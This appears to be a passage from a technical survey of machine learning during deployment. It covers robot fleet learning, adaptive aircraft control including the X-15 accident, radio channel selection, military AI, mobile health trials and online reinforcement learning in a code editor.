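*Learning from Fleet Experience* proposes a simpler way for a fleet to learn, called Collective Experience Learning, which has no critic. During this stage, operators only label each attempt a success or failure, reset the scene and watch for safety problems, without correcting the robots. The starting policies still came from human teaching, through demonstrations and HG-DAgger.

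The robots copy actions only from successful attempts, and use failures to decide which of those actions to practise more. When an attempt fails, the software takes about three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end. It searches the successful attempts, including those by other robots, for the ten most similar passages, and can match the same motions performed at different speeds. It adds a second before and after each match, then makes training more likely to use the actions in these longer passages. For example, if a robot fails to get a plug into a socket, it will practise successful insertions more often.

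Each block of successful actions has a priority, initially 0.5. After a failure, the software multiplies all priorities by 0.88, then adds as much as 1 to a block's priority for each matching passage it overlaps. A block entirely within one match rises to 1.44, while one outside all matches falls to 0.44. Training then uses the matching block about 3.3 times as often as the other. If the robots stop failing at that step, new recordings gradually reduce the emphasis on it.

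This is supervised learning, since the network learns to reproduce recorded actions, and it is not conventional reinforcement learning. The two are nevertheless related. If $J(\theta)$ is the probability of success with parameters $\theta$, then

$$\nabla J(\theta)=J(\theta)\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A_t\mid o_t)\,\Big|\,\text{success}\Big].$$

The expectation on the right is the direction in which training moves the parameters when it copies successful attempts. Moving in this direction also increases the probability of success, so a small enough step improves the policy. The argument assumes that the successes come from the current policy, but the real buffer also contains attempts by older versions. Success and failure labels also don't record how a robot succeeded. If a robot knocks over a cup but still packs the phone, it may learn to knock over the cup again.

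The researchers trained a separate policy for each of the five tasks in the RLT table. With the largest fleet for each task, the average success rate rose from 81.0% to 97.3%, compared with 85.0% for RLT. Learning from 96 robots raised the success rate for packing phones from 79.2% to 98.3%, or 118 of 120 trials on two other robots of the same model. With only four or eight robots, learning made the policy worse.

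| Robots that learned to pack phones | Success afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 79.2% |
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets had both more data and more varied data, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The researchers suggest that small fleets did not collect enough varied successes to cover the ways in which the policy failed. Either way, the table is discouraging for a lone search robot. The procedure worked well with 96 robots, but with four the success rate fell by 28 percentage points. In phone charging, it fell from 60.0% to 40.0% with two robots.

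The method's performance also depends on its settings. With 16 robots, the researchers tried six variations of the phone-packing procedure, and four of them ended below the starting policy. Copying all successes equally, without searching for similar passages, gave 64.2%, despite the theoretical argument for copying successes. Sending out new policies five times as often gave 75.0% instead of 86.7%. More frequent updates are therefore not always better, and a team on a mission could not run 120 test trials to find the right update interval.

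Equipment faults were common. The 96-robot session lasted almost eight hours, including an hour's break, and had 30 incidents on 22 robots. The researchers grouped incidents that started close together and counted one fault event every 22 minutes across the fleet. A single robot averaged about one incident per 22 hours of operation. Network and computer problems started 19 of the incidents, and problems with hardware such as joints, batteries and sensors started 9.

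The fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time to these faults, because the other robots continued while one restarted. If a robot were searching alone, the search would stop during a restart. At the same fault rate, it would have about a 24% chance of at least one incident in a six-hour search, and damaged buildings are harder on machines than a training hall.

Restarts can also be dangerous because the robots received their movement commands from remote computers. A command meant for the situation before a crash could arrive after the restart and move the arm wrongly. If the software stored that command with the new camera images, the robot would also learn from mismatched data. The researchers prevented both problems by giving each restarted process a new identity and discarding replies addressed to the old one.

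### Whether practice on one task helps with another

Both fleet experiments tested the robots on tasks they had practised. A search robot will meet rooms and objects that are new to it, so it matters whether learning carries over to them. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulation. A robot arm had to pick up household objects in different rooms, starting from a policy that succeeded about 30% of the time.

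The researchers varied the number of training tasks from 1 to 144. In each of ten rounds, the robot tried every task 20 times with a frozen policy and learned only afterwards. With 144 tasks, that makes 28,800 attempts. They compared three ways to learn from them:

- fine-tuning the policy on successful attempts;
- leaving the policy frozen, and letting a critic choose the best of 32 movements that the policy proposes;
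- using a critic to change the policy itself, with a method called OGPO.

All three methods improved on the practised tasks. On new tasks, the two methods with a critic did much better than fine-tuning on successes alone. Success rose by up to 58 percentage points for familiar objects in new rooms, and by up to 39 points for new objects. These gains required varied training. After practice on a single task, the robots did worse than before on unfamiliar objects, a form of forgetting. Practice with more objects helped with both new objects and new rooms, but practice with one object in more rooms hardly helped with new objects.

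This matters for live learning because one mission is likely to provide many similar experiences. A robot that spends an hour on the stairs of one building may improve there but get worse at something it is not practising, and nobody would notice until it reached the next task. Korniak and colleagues also found that updating the whole model improved performance on the practised tasks more than updating only the part that generates movements. However, the full update reduced success on unfamiliar objects by 10.6 points, compared with 2.2 points for the smaller one.

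Freezing the policy and training only a critic avoids some of this damage. For wine bottles, which none of the training sets included, this approach reached 44% success after practice on 144 tasks, while OGPO reached only 12%, far below the starting policy. But freezing the policy does not make the robot's behaviour safe. If the policy proposes a harmful movement 1% of the time, there is a 28% chance that at least one of 32 independent proposals is harmful, and a critic that wrongly scores it highest will select it. Because the critic helps select actions, anyone testing the robot has to test the policy and critic together.

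Korniak and colleagues found that critics that predict a distribution of values worked poorly across many tasks, whereas in *Learning While Deploying* a distribution raised the average on long tasks from 0.78 to 0.91. Neither result refutes the other, because the designs and test settings differ. *Learning While Deploying* keeps a critic that predicts a single number and uses the distribution only to summarise that critic's values over recorded actions. One study also used simulated picking and the other physical robots.

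### How far these trials are from a mission

The fleet robots could fail without doing much harm. In the 96-robot session, they made 9,834 attempts to pack a phone. If the failure rate was between 20.8%, as in the tests before training, and 1.7%, as in the tests afterwards, then between about 160 and 2,000 attempts failed. Each failure took a few minutes and perhaps damaged a box, but it gave the software another example of what to practise. A search robot that falls through a floor provides only one example, because it can't continue learning after the fall. The 98.3% success rate was measured after training, so it doesn't show the regret during training.

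Someone also had to end and restart every attempt. The fleet finished 24 attempts per minute, and operators had to label each one and put the phone, cable and box back. They could label the attempts because they could see whether the box was closed and complete. A building search has no such labels and no reset. Without a label, *Learning While Deploying* has no reward to pass back, and Collective Experience Learning has no basis for choosing which attempts to copy.

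Partial observation was a minor problem in these tasks. The robots had three cameras at close range, although their arms or a lid could block the view. The policies in both fleet experiments choose movements from the current images, the joint positions and an instruction, with no belief state or record of earlier observations. Those inputs are enough for packing a box on a table, but a search robot with such a policy would act the same way at a door whether or not its detector had raised an alarm there a minute earlier.

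The fleets also depended on fast, reliable connections. In *Learning While Deploying*, the robots run the policy themselves, so a robot that loses contact can still act, but it can't contribute experience or receive updates. In Collective Experience Learning, the robots need a reply from the remote computers for every block of movements. A dedicated link carried 30 gigabits per second, and a single attempt at packing a phone produced 1.58 gigabytes of data. Sending that data over a radio link of 10 megabits per second would take 21 minutes.

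## Field tests of learning from sensors and radio networks

A robot that has lost its radio link gets no labels, corrections or new policies, but it can still compare its predicted motion with its actual motion. It can measure this *prediction error* many times a second without an operator. Since the late 1950s, engineers have been testing aircraft controllers that adjust themselves in flight, so aviation has decades of evidence on machines whose behaviour changes while a person depends on them.

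### Correcting a model in flight

Suppose a 2 kg drone runs its motors at a setting that should accelerate it eastwards at 1 m/s², but its sensors measure only 0.4 m/s². The missing 0.6 m/s² corresponds to a force of 1.2 newtons, presumably from wind. The controller can keep an estimate $\hat f$ of that force and correct it after each measurement $f$ by a fraction $k$ of the error:

$$\hat f\leftarrow\hat f+k\,(f-\hat f).$$

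With $k=0.2$ and 50 measurements a second, about 89% of the error is gone after a fifth of a second, and the drone can lean into the wind by the right amount. A larger $k$ would remove the error faster but would also follow more of the sensor noise.

This is a simple form of *adaptive control*. A designer supplies the goal, usually a path to follow, and the controller corrects its model of the machine to keep to that path. The error shows the direction and size of the mistake in the estimate, so the controller doesn't have to find these by trying different actions. A reinforcement learner gets only a score, so it has to search for actions that would score better. That search can discover a better path, whereas an adaptive controller can only follow the path it was given, even if that path leads into a wall.

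An estimate of the wind could equally count as a belief about a hidden force. But a controller that changes how strongly it reacts to errors, as the controllers on two NASA aircraft did, is learning live because it changes its policy.

### Twelve minutes of flight data

A controller that estimates only the current force always lags slightly when the force changes. Suppose the air pushes on the drone with 1 newton at an airspeed of 5 m/s, and the force grows with the square of the airspeed. When the drone turns and its airspeed doubles, the force rises to 4 newtons, but the controller still uses 1 newton until it updates its estimate. A controller that estimated the coefficient $a$ in $f=a v^2$ would have found $a=0.04$ during the slower flight and predicted the 4 newtons immediately.

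Real airflow around a drone is too complicated for such a formula. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, trained a neural network to take its place. Their controller predicts the force as

$$\hat f=\phi(x)\,\hat a,$$

where $x$ describes the drone's motion and motor commands, $\phi$ is the network's output and $\hat a$ is a short list of coefficients. The training data came from 12 minutes of flight in six wind conditions. During training, a second network tried to tell from $\phi$ which wind the data came from, and the method trained $\phi$ to make this impossible. What all winds have in common therefore ends up in $\phi$, and what is specific to one wind ends up in $\hat a$. In flight, $\phi$ stays frozen and only $\hat a$ changes. The update uses both the error in the predicted force and the drone's distance from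 its intended path.

In a wind tunnel, at wind speeds of up to 12.1 m/s, the drone's average tracking error was 66% lower than with a conventional nonlinear controller, and 42% and 35% lower than with two advanced controllers that estimate the force directly. A version with the same update rule but no trained network performed about as well as the two advanced controllers, so most of the advantage probably came from the training before the flight. The drone also flew through gates only slightly wider than itself and worked outdoors with only its onboard sensors.

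O'Connell and colleagues adapted only a few numbers in flight rather than the whole network. A drone's computer could not update the whole network as fast as the control loop runs, and the changed network might produce unpredictable outputs that destabilise the drone. Having so few numbers to adjust also let them prove that the controller remains stable even if the trained network is somewhat wrong. The proof concerns how well the drone follows its path. If a damaged propeller causes forces that no mixture of the learned functions can reproduce, the drone may remain stable but fly too inaccurately to pass through a narrow doorway. The researchers also gave the drone its path in advance, whereas a search drone has to find one.

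### Feeling the ground through the legs

A walking robot can use similar errors to adapt without changing its policy's parameters. Besides the latest joint angles, the policy can receive, as context, a short record of recent commands and the joints' responses. If a foot sinks 4 cm further than predicted, the ground is probably soft, and if it slides under load, the ground is slippery. Before deployment, engineers train the policy in simulation with randomly varied friction, slopes and loads, so it learns how to step after each kind of record.

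O'Connell and colleagues mention a four-legged robot whose controller handled difficult natural terrain after training under randomly varied physical conditions. They say such training aims for good average performance across many conditions rather than precise control in one.

A rescue robot's foot can feel only the ground it already stands on, and a cracked slab may feel as firm as a sound one until it breaks.

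### An aircraft and a pilot that both learn

In 2006 NASA tested live learning on a heavily modified F-15 fighter with a pilot on board. The flight computer held a *reference model*, a formula for how a well-behaved aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick. Three small neural networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, corrected the controls when the real aircraft responded differently. Each network multiplied its inputs $B_a$ by weights $W$ and added up the results. Every 0.0125 seconds it changed the weights by

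$$\Delta W=-G\,U_{\text{err}}\,B_a\,\Delta t,$$

apart from a damping term, where $U_{\text{err}}$ measures the error in the response and $G$ sets the speed of learning. The engineers limited the size of the weights. They also added *dead zones*, so that the networks ignored errors below 120% of those seen in moderately aggressive simulated flying.

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes tests in which software froze one side of the horizontal tail to imitate a failure. With that side frozen, pulling the stick back produced only half the normal pitching force and also rolled the aircraft. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Without the simulated failure, both gave a 2 for precise tracking.

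| Position of the frozen surface | Pilot A without adaptation | Pilot A with adaptation | Pilot B without adaptation | Pilot B with adaptation (pitch / roll) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| 2° from neutral | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| 4° from neutral | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

Adaptation did not consistently improve the ratings. It made the aircraft respond faster in pitch, and in one case it reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%. But in two of pilot B's three flights it led to a *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses keep each other going.

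Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem to one weight in the pitch network, which fed rolling motion into the pitch control. A larger weight in the roll network would have cancelled this side effect, but that weight hardly changed because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating. The dead zone was meant to keep the network from learning from trivial errors, but it also kept the network from learning from an error that the pilot rated 7. A smaller dead zone would let the network respond but could make it too sensitive.

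The pilots were also learning. Pilot A's rating for the same failure improved from 5 to 3 between two test days without any adaptation by the network. The pilot had unconsciously begun to push the stick diagonally to cancel the roll. This makes pitch and roll rise and fall together, which could also affect how the network adjusts its weights. Testing the network with one pilot may not predict what it will learn with another, or with the same pilot a week later.

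Bosworth, *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, reports that adaptation helped more clearly against a different failure, in which software changed how the small wings near the nose moved and made the aircraft less stable. Two margins measure how far a control loop is from instability. The gain margin here is how much weaker the loop's response could become before the aircraft loses stability, and the phase margin is how much extra lag, in degrees, it could tolerate. In the most severe case that NASA flew both with and without adaptation, adaptation raised the gain margin from about 18% to 44% and the phase margin from 17° to 46°. With the mildest failure, it made almost no difference to the phase margin.

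However, the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, and one reached its limit. The aircraft then matched the reference model better but had less margin against fast oscillations, and Bosworth warns that further adaptation could eventually have set off vibrations in the airframe. The network was reducing the only error it could measure, which did not include the stability margin. Bosworth also had to treat the weights as constant to calculate the margins, so these figures describe the controller at particular moments and not the learning process.

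NASA later flew improved versions, which Burken, Hanson and colleagues describe in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. In all these tests, a separate flight-critical processor enforced limits on the experimental software, and the failures were simulated, so they could be switched off, unlike real damage to a search robot.

### The X-15 accident

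NASA had flown a much simpler adaptive system four decades earlier on the X-15, a rocket plane that a bomber carried up and released at about 14 km. The plane could climb above 100 km, where the air is too thin for its tail to have any effect, and return to dense air minutes later. A controller with a fixed *gain*, the factor that determines how far the tail moves for a given error, would tend to react too weakly in thin air or too strongly in dense air.

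One of the three X-15s therefore had a system called the MH-96, which adjusted the gain itself. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised the gain until the controls began to tremble slightly, then kept the trembling below a set level. This effectively held the gain close to the point of instability throughout the flight, without needing an accurate model of the aircraft. The aircraft flew 65 times with the MH-96, and NASA considered it better than the fixed-gain X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere because it damped unwanted motion earlier in the descent.

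The trembling was an unreliable signal. Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's own movements could look like instability, so the system lowered the gain when the pilot needed it most. Very large commands overloaded the electronics and hid the trembling, so the gain rose too far. The tail surfaces could move at no more than 26 degrees per second. If the system commanded faster movement, they lagged behind, and the lag could keep an oscillation going. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so a pitch command could leave no movement for roll. The pilot briefly lost roll control this way on two flights.

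On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams died when this aircraft broke up. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the sequence:

| Time after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | Arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbs the electrical system |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports malfunction lights for the flight-data computer and instruments |
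| 1 min 33 s | He begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, and the aircraft starts to drift to the right |
| 2 min 58 s | He switches to direct control of the small steering rockets |
| 3 min 54 s | He reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an upside-down dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The adaptive system drives the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

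Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, but that the adaptive system did not start the accident. The experiment's motor had never undergone environmental testing, because managers did not require it for equipment that was not critical to flight. The main attitude instrument had two display modes, and Adams's control movements suggest that he mistook one for the other. He also apparently forgot to disengage the adaptive system when he took direct control. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. Ground controllers had evidence of trouble within a minute of release but kept telling him he looked good. The flight would very likely have been recoverable if they had aborted the mission when they first saw clear signs of malfunction.

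*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also emphasises that electrical, control and instrument failures together shaped the pilot's decisions. An adaptive system adds to this problem because its settings depend on earlier events. After three minutes of electrical noise, Adams could not easily predict how the controls would respond.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, give the controller a larger role. In their simulation, one tail surface loses 80% of its effect 80 seconds into the flight. The aircraft drifts, enters a spin and crashes because the controller's adjustable gains cannot compensate. With a modern adaptive controller, the aircraft survives the same failure. Among other improvements, this controller calculates how much of the error comes from a control surface that has reached its limit, and learns only from the rest.

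That improvement addresses a real weakness of the MH-96, but the simulation is weaker evidence about what caused the crash. The 80% loss is an assumption, and the simulation reproduced neither the excessive wing-rocking nor the recovery from the spin. Dydek and colleagues also claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with their design, which one simulated failure cannot show. In their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), they write more carefully about how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

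*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the accident the only one in aerospace to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Few crewed vehicles have had adaptive control, so this record doesn't establish that it is safe. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* acknowledges that the adaptive system contributed to the accident, and reports that the adaptive control planned for the Space Launch System, a large rocket, borrows from the X-15 system's design.

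### Choosing a radio channel

A radio under interference gets much poorer feedback than an aircraft. If a message fails, the radio learns that this channel did not work, but not which other channel would have. It has to try them, so this is reinforcement learning in a simple form. The reward $r$ is 1 if an acknowledgement comes back and 0 if not, and the radio updates its estimate of the success rate on the channel $c$ that it used:

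$$\hat p_c\leftarrow\hat p_c+\alpha\,(r-\hat p_c).$$

Suppose 180 of 200 messages on channel 1 have succeeded, and the radio estimates a 60% success rate for channel 2. Then a jammer blocks channel 1. If the radio uses a plain average, it will need 100 failures before its estimate for channel 1 drops to 60%. With a constant step size of $\alpha=0.1$, it needs only four, but four messages lost behind a steel door will also make it give up a good channel.

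A missing acknowledgement is also ambiguous, because either the message or the acknowledgement may have been lost. Suppose channel 1 delivers 95% of messages but returns only 60% of the acknowledgements, while channel 2 delivers 70% and returns 90%. The sender then receives acknowledgements for 57% of its messages on channel 1 and 63% on channel 2, so the radio will choose channel 2, although it loses six times as many messages. That would be a bad choice for sending an operator's command to stop. The sender could correct its estimate of each channel's delivery rate if the receiver occasionally reported how many messages had arrived, provided those reports got through.

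Delays also hide the state. If an acknowledgement normally takes two seconds and the radio sends ten messages a second, it will send about 20 into a jammed channel before the first acknowledgement is overdue. Teammates' reported positions also go out of date. A firefighter who walks at 1 m/s may be anywhere within 5 m of the position in a five-second-old message, so a robot should spread its belief over that area instead of treating the message as current.

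A radio can explore other channels with little risk by using them to send duplicates of messages that it also sends on a reliable channel. A jammer makes the problem harder because it can learn which channel the radio prefers. If the jammer can block one of five equally good channels at a time, it stops every message when it predicts every choice, but only a fifth of them on average when the radio chooses at random each time.

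The US defence research agency DARPA started two programmes on related problems in the early 2010s. Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare aimed to jam unfamiliar communication networks, and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures aimed to counter unfamiliar radars, both during the encounter. These aims show that DARPA saw a need for live learning, but not that equipment in service can do it.

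### What is public about military systems

Public accounts of military AI often use "adaptive" for systems that replan with fixed parameters. Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, describes a demonstration in California by the company Scout AI. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned a mission and passed tasks to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and drones. One drone then destroyed an unarmed truck without human intervention during the attack. The company's chief executive contrasts this "adaptive autonomy" with older systems that follow scripts. But the learning Jacobs describes took place before the demonstration, when the company retrained general-purpose models for planning and perception. The company expected the system to need at least another year before it was ready for use.

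Engineers used reinforcement learning in simulation to train programs to fly the X-62A, a modified US Air Force F-16. The programs then flew the aircraft in mock combat with safety pilots on board, and engineers revised the software between flights.

There are also signs of interest in adaptation during flight. According to *X-15 in flight*, a photograph caption from Edwards Air Force Base, the US Air Force Test Pilot School validated an adaptive controller that was much more robust than the X-15's and was meant to suit any aircraft with electronic flight controls. This controller is a successor to the NASA work, so it concerns how an aircraft follows commands, not which targets or tactics it chooses.

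Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, reports that militaries are increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning for drones to keep up with new threats, though this does not mean they are close to using it. In *federated* training, each unit trains on its own recordings and shares the resulting parameter changes, so the raw video can stay where it is. This is live learning if nobody tests the combined policy before the drones fly with it. Sharing the changes requires a fast connection. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of changes to a 10-billion-parameter model is 20 gigabytes, which would take almost four and a half hours to send over a radio link of 10 megabits per second.

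## Records of software that learns from its users in service

Public accounts of learning in military systems mostly describe plans and demonstrations. Developers of health apps and coding tools have published more, because some of their software has learned for months from people who relied on it. Most of the experiments with human teachers lasted only minutes. The developers' records also cover ordinary users, who ignore messages, lose interest and may stop using the product.

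Mistakes made by software that learns from its users usually do little harm and are easy to reverse. A person can dismiss an unwanted notification, and a programmer can delete a bad line of code. The software can therefore experiment in ways that would be too dangerous for a robot on a damaged floor, so a good safety record in an app is weak evidence that the same learning method would be safe in a rescue robot.

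### Health apps that learn during a trial

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes its second trial, which lasted 90 days. The participants had raised blood pressure and wore an activity tracker. Five times a day, at times each participant had chosen, the app decided whether to send a suggestion suited to the moment. It could consider factors such as location and recent activity.

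As Gazi and colleagues explain, the reward was the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes, plus an estimate of later effects that the researchers made from the first trial. Because of the logarithm, an increase from 100 to 200 steps counts as much as one from 1,000 to 2,000. The signal is very noisy because, whatever the app does, a participant may walk 2,000 steps when the bus doesn't come, or none during a meeting.

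Oralytics is a similar system for people at risk of dental disease. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024, and each patient took part for 70 days, using an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing. Twice a day, before the patient's usual brushing time, the program decided whether to send an encouraging message. Its inputs were the time of day, how well the patient had brushed and how many messages they had received in the past week, and whether they had opened the app the day before. These inputs didn't show whether the patient was ill, travelling or tired of the messages.

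Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, give the reward as

$$R=Q-C,$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the next brushing and $C$ is a cost for sending a message. One part of the cost applies if the patient already brushes well and has recently received many messages. Another applies to anyone who has received too many. Suppose the designers set these parts at 10 and 20 seconds of good brushing. When both apply, a message is worth sending only if it adds more than 30 seconds. The cost stands in for future annoyance and loss of interest, which the toothbrush cannot measure.

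Both apps explore with versions of posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling. They send a message with roughly the probability that it would do more good than sending nothing. If a message is estimated to add 5 seconds of brushing, with a standard error of 10 seconds, the probability of a real benefit is about 69%. If more data reduce the standard error to 2.5 seconds, the probability rises to about 98%.

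The designers also set limits that keep this probability away from 0 and 1, so the program never stops exploring. Some participants therefore get the option that looks worse, which gives the researchers better data for comparing the two later. This is acceptable when the worse option is an unnecessary message, but a search robot with the same rule would keep crossing some of the slabs it had rated unsafe.

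### Learning from one person or from everyone

In its second and third trials, HeartSteps learned a separate policy for each person. Oralytics instead pooled data from all patients and updated one shared policy every Sunday morning. Both are examples of live learning because their parameters changed during the trials.

Pooling data across patients can reveal effects too small to detect in one patient's data. Suppose a message raises the average reward by a tenth of the reward's standard deviation, and the program sends one at half of the decision times. After $n$ decisions, the standard error of the estimated effect is roughly $2/\sqrt n$ standard deviations. One Oralytics patient provided data from 140 decisions, which gives a standard error of 0.17, too large to detect an effect of 0.1. The 72 patients with usable data provided 10,080 decisions, which gives a standard error of 0.02. This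 is small enough to detect the effect if people respond alike and their results are independent.

Patients may respond differently to the same message. If a message adds 10 seconds of brushing for half of the patients and removes 10 seconds for the other half, the pooled estimate is zero, and the shared policy serves neither group unless the program observes something that distinguishes them. Trella and colleagues compared learning with and without pooling in a simulation built from the trial data. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 without it. They conclude that pooling was worthwhile, but the benefit was tiny, and there was practically none among the patients who brushed least well.

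Pooling also lets one patient's data change what every other patient receives. Gazi and colleagues point out that this generally invalidates standard statistical methods, which assume that participants' records are independent.

### Distinguishing learning from luck

A program that explores at random can appear to have learned something when its results are due to chance. Trella and colleagues tested for this in 16 kinds of situation. For each one, they simulated the trial 500 times with messages that had no effect in that situation, then checked whether the estimates from the real trial stood out from the simulated ones. Three of the situations show the range of results.

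| Time | Brushing in the past week | Messages in the past week | Opened the app the day before | Program's estimate | Stands out from chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | Poor (28 seconds) | At 20% of decision times | No | A message helps | Yes |
| Morning | Nearly ideal (100 seconds) | At 45% of decision times | Yes | A message doesn't help | Yes |
| Morning | Poor (28 seconds) | At 45% of decision times | No | A message helps | No |

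In the last case, the estimate had risen steadily over the weeks, and a graph of it looked like successful learning.

*Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in HeartSteps. For one of its 91 users, the program's estimates favoured sending suggestions almost from the start. For another, they mostly did so only at times of day when the person's step counts had been steady. Both patterns look like personalisation, but if 5% of users showed such a pattern by luck, a trial of this size would contain four or five of them. An operator who watches a search robot's estimates settle would also need to check whether the pattern could be luck, which would require a good simulator of the building.

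A program can learn from its users without improving their health. Trella and colleagues leave the effect of the messages on brushing to a separate analysis. The learning program made the decisions for every patient, so the trial had no group with a frozen policy for comparison. They planned a randomised controlled trial as the next phase.

### What failed, and what the software did then

The learning program in Oralytics depended on a toothbrush, a phone app, a central controller and a rented server. Trella and colleagues prepared three fallback rules in case something went wrong:

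- If the app cannot get new decisions, it follows the last schedule it received. The server makes a schedule every morning for all of the patient's remaining days.
- If the server cannot work out a schedule, it decides by the equivalent of a coin toss whether to send each message.
- If data are missing or malformed, the program stores what it has but does not learn from it.

The trial needed all three. Its log records faults on 109 patient-days, 94 of them from two outages of the learning service that lasted two days each. The stored schedules covered these outages. Despite the rules, a separate engineering error ruined the data of 7 of the 79 patients.

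*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares Oralytics with MiWaves, an app for young adults who use cannabis. On the first day of the MiWaves trial, staff removed several fraudulent participants, but the learning program did not receive this information, so its participant list no longer matched the real one and one participant got the decision meant for another. Later the server ran out of memory and crashed during a daily update. After the restart, the program kept using its previous policy until an update succeeded the next day.

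The researchers also checked whether the learned policies sent an unreasonable number of messages or produced probabilities outside the permitted range, and found neither fault in either trial. The faults they describe in detail came from servers, databases and communication between programs, which suggests that anyone certifying a learning machine should examine these at least as closely as the learning rule. The checks would catch only extreme behaviour, so a policy that sent an ordinary number of messages at the wrong times would pass.

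Staff noticed one of the faults themselves when they saw on their dashboard that very few patients had any messages scheduled. The controller had not waited long enough for the schedules and had sent blank ones to some of the phones. Engineers fixed this on the next business day. That was fast enough for a dental study, but a building search would need a much faster fix.

The coin toss is a safe fallback only because both options are harmless, so a robot that loses its policy in front of a cracked slab must not use one. A robot on a mission would do better to keep an earlier, tested policy on board, much as MiWaves kept its old rules, although that policy may lack what the robot has since learned about the building.

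### Why designers also revise systems between trials

Gazi and colleagues survey the statistics of such systems and conclude that data for learning within one deployment are usually scarce. HeartSteps made at most 450 decisions per person in 90 days, and too many messages could have driven people away. Data from earlier participants help less if new participants differ from them. A method guaranteed to have low regret over the long run may still do badly at the start, and in health care early decisions can matter a great deal to the person.

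Nobody can measure the regret of a real deployment, because that would require knowing the best possible policy. A rescue team could count the rooms its robot searched but not the rooms an ideal robot would have searched in the same building.

Designers cope with scarce data by using simpler models, which need fewer observations but may be wrong in known ways. HeartSteps used an estimate from the first trial of how today's suggestions affect next week's walking, rather than learning this from each participant. But simplification can make learning unstable, so one good test run may not predict the next. Gazi and colleagues describe a result in which researchers repeatedly ran a common learning algorithm with too simple a model of the reward in the same environment, and it ended up with different probabilities for the same action in the same state.

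These systems would need revision even with more data, because their purpose and surroundings change. The first HeartSteps trial studied sedentary adults in the American Midwest and chose its suggestions at random, without learning. The next two trials studied people with high blood pressure in the Northwest, and the fourth studied people with obesity in the Southwest. Between trials, the researchers removed suggestions that did not work, changed the reward and added new sensors. Software that learns in service can't make such changes itself, because it can only choose among the actions its designers gave it, using the sensors and reward they chose. If smoke makes a search robot's thermal camera useless, the robot may learn to rely on it less, but only engineers can add a radar.

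Between trials, researchers can test the next learner on simulated people. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) describes a simulation that starts from a large set of observational health data. The researchers treated the second and third HeartSteps trials as future trials for the simulation to predict, then refined it with data from those trials to prepare for the fourth.

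Researchers running clinical trials have a further reason to separate learning from redesign. The policy may change during the trial, but they normally have to fix the learning algorithm in advance so that they can say afterwards which treatment they tested. Regulators of medical software face the related question of which changes they can approve in advance.

### A code editor that learns from accepted suggestions

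The code editor Cursor collects far more data than any health trial. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports more than 400 million requests per day. That is about 40,000 times the number of usable decisions from the whole Oralytics trial.

Suppose the company wants the model to show a suggestion only if the programmer is at least 25% likely to accept it. Jain explains that a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing will achieve this. If $p$ is the probability of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

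$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.25. The reward in actual use is more complicated and also takes the size of the suggestion into account.

Cursor's training method resembles COACH but uses this reward in place of an operator's ratings. The method needs users' responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor keeps releasing new versions. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor has so many users that it doesn't need a replay buffer.

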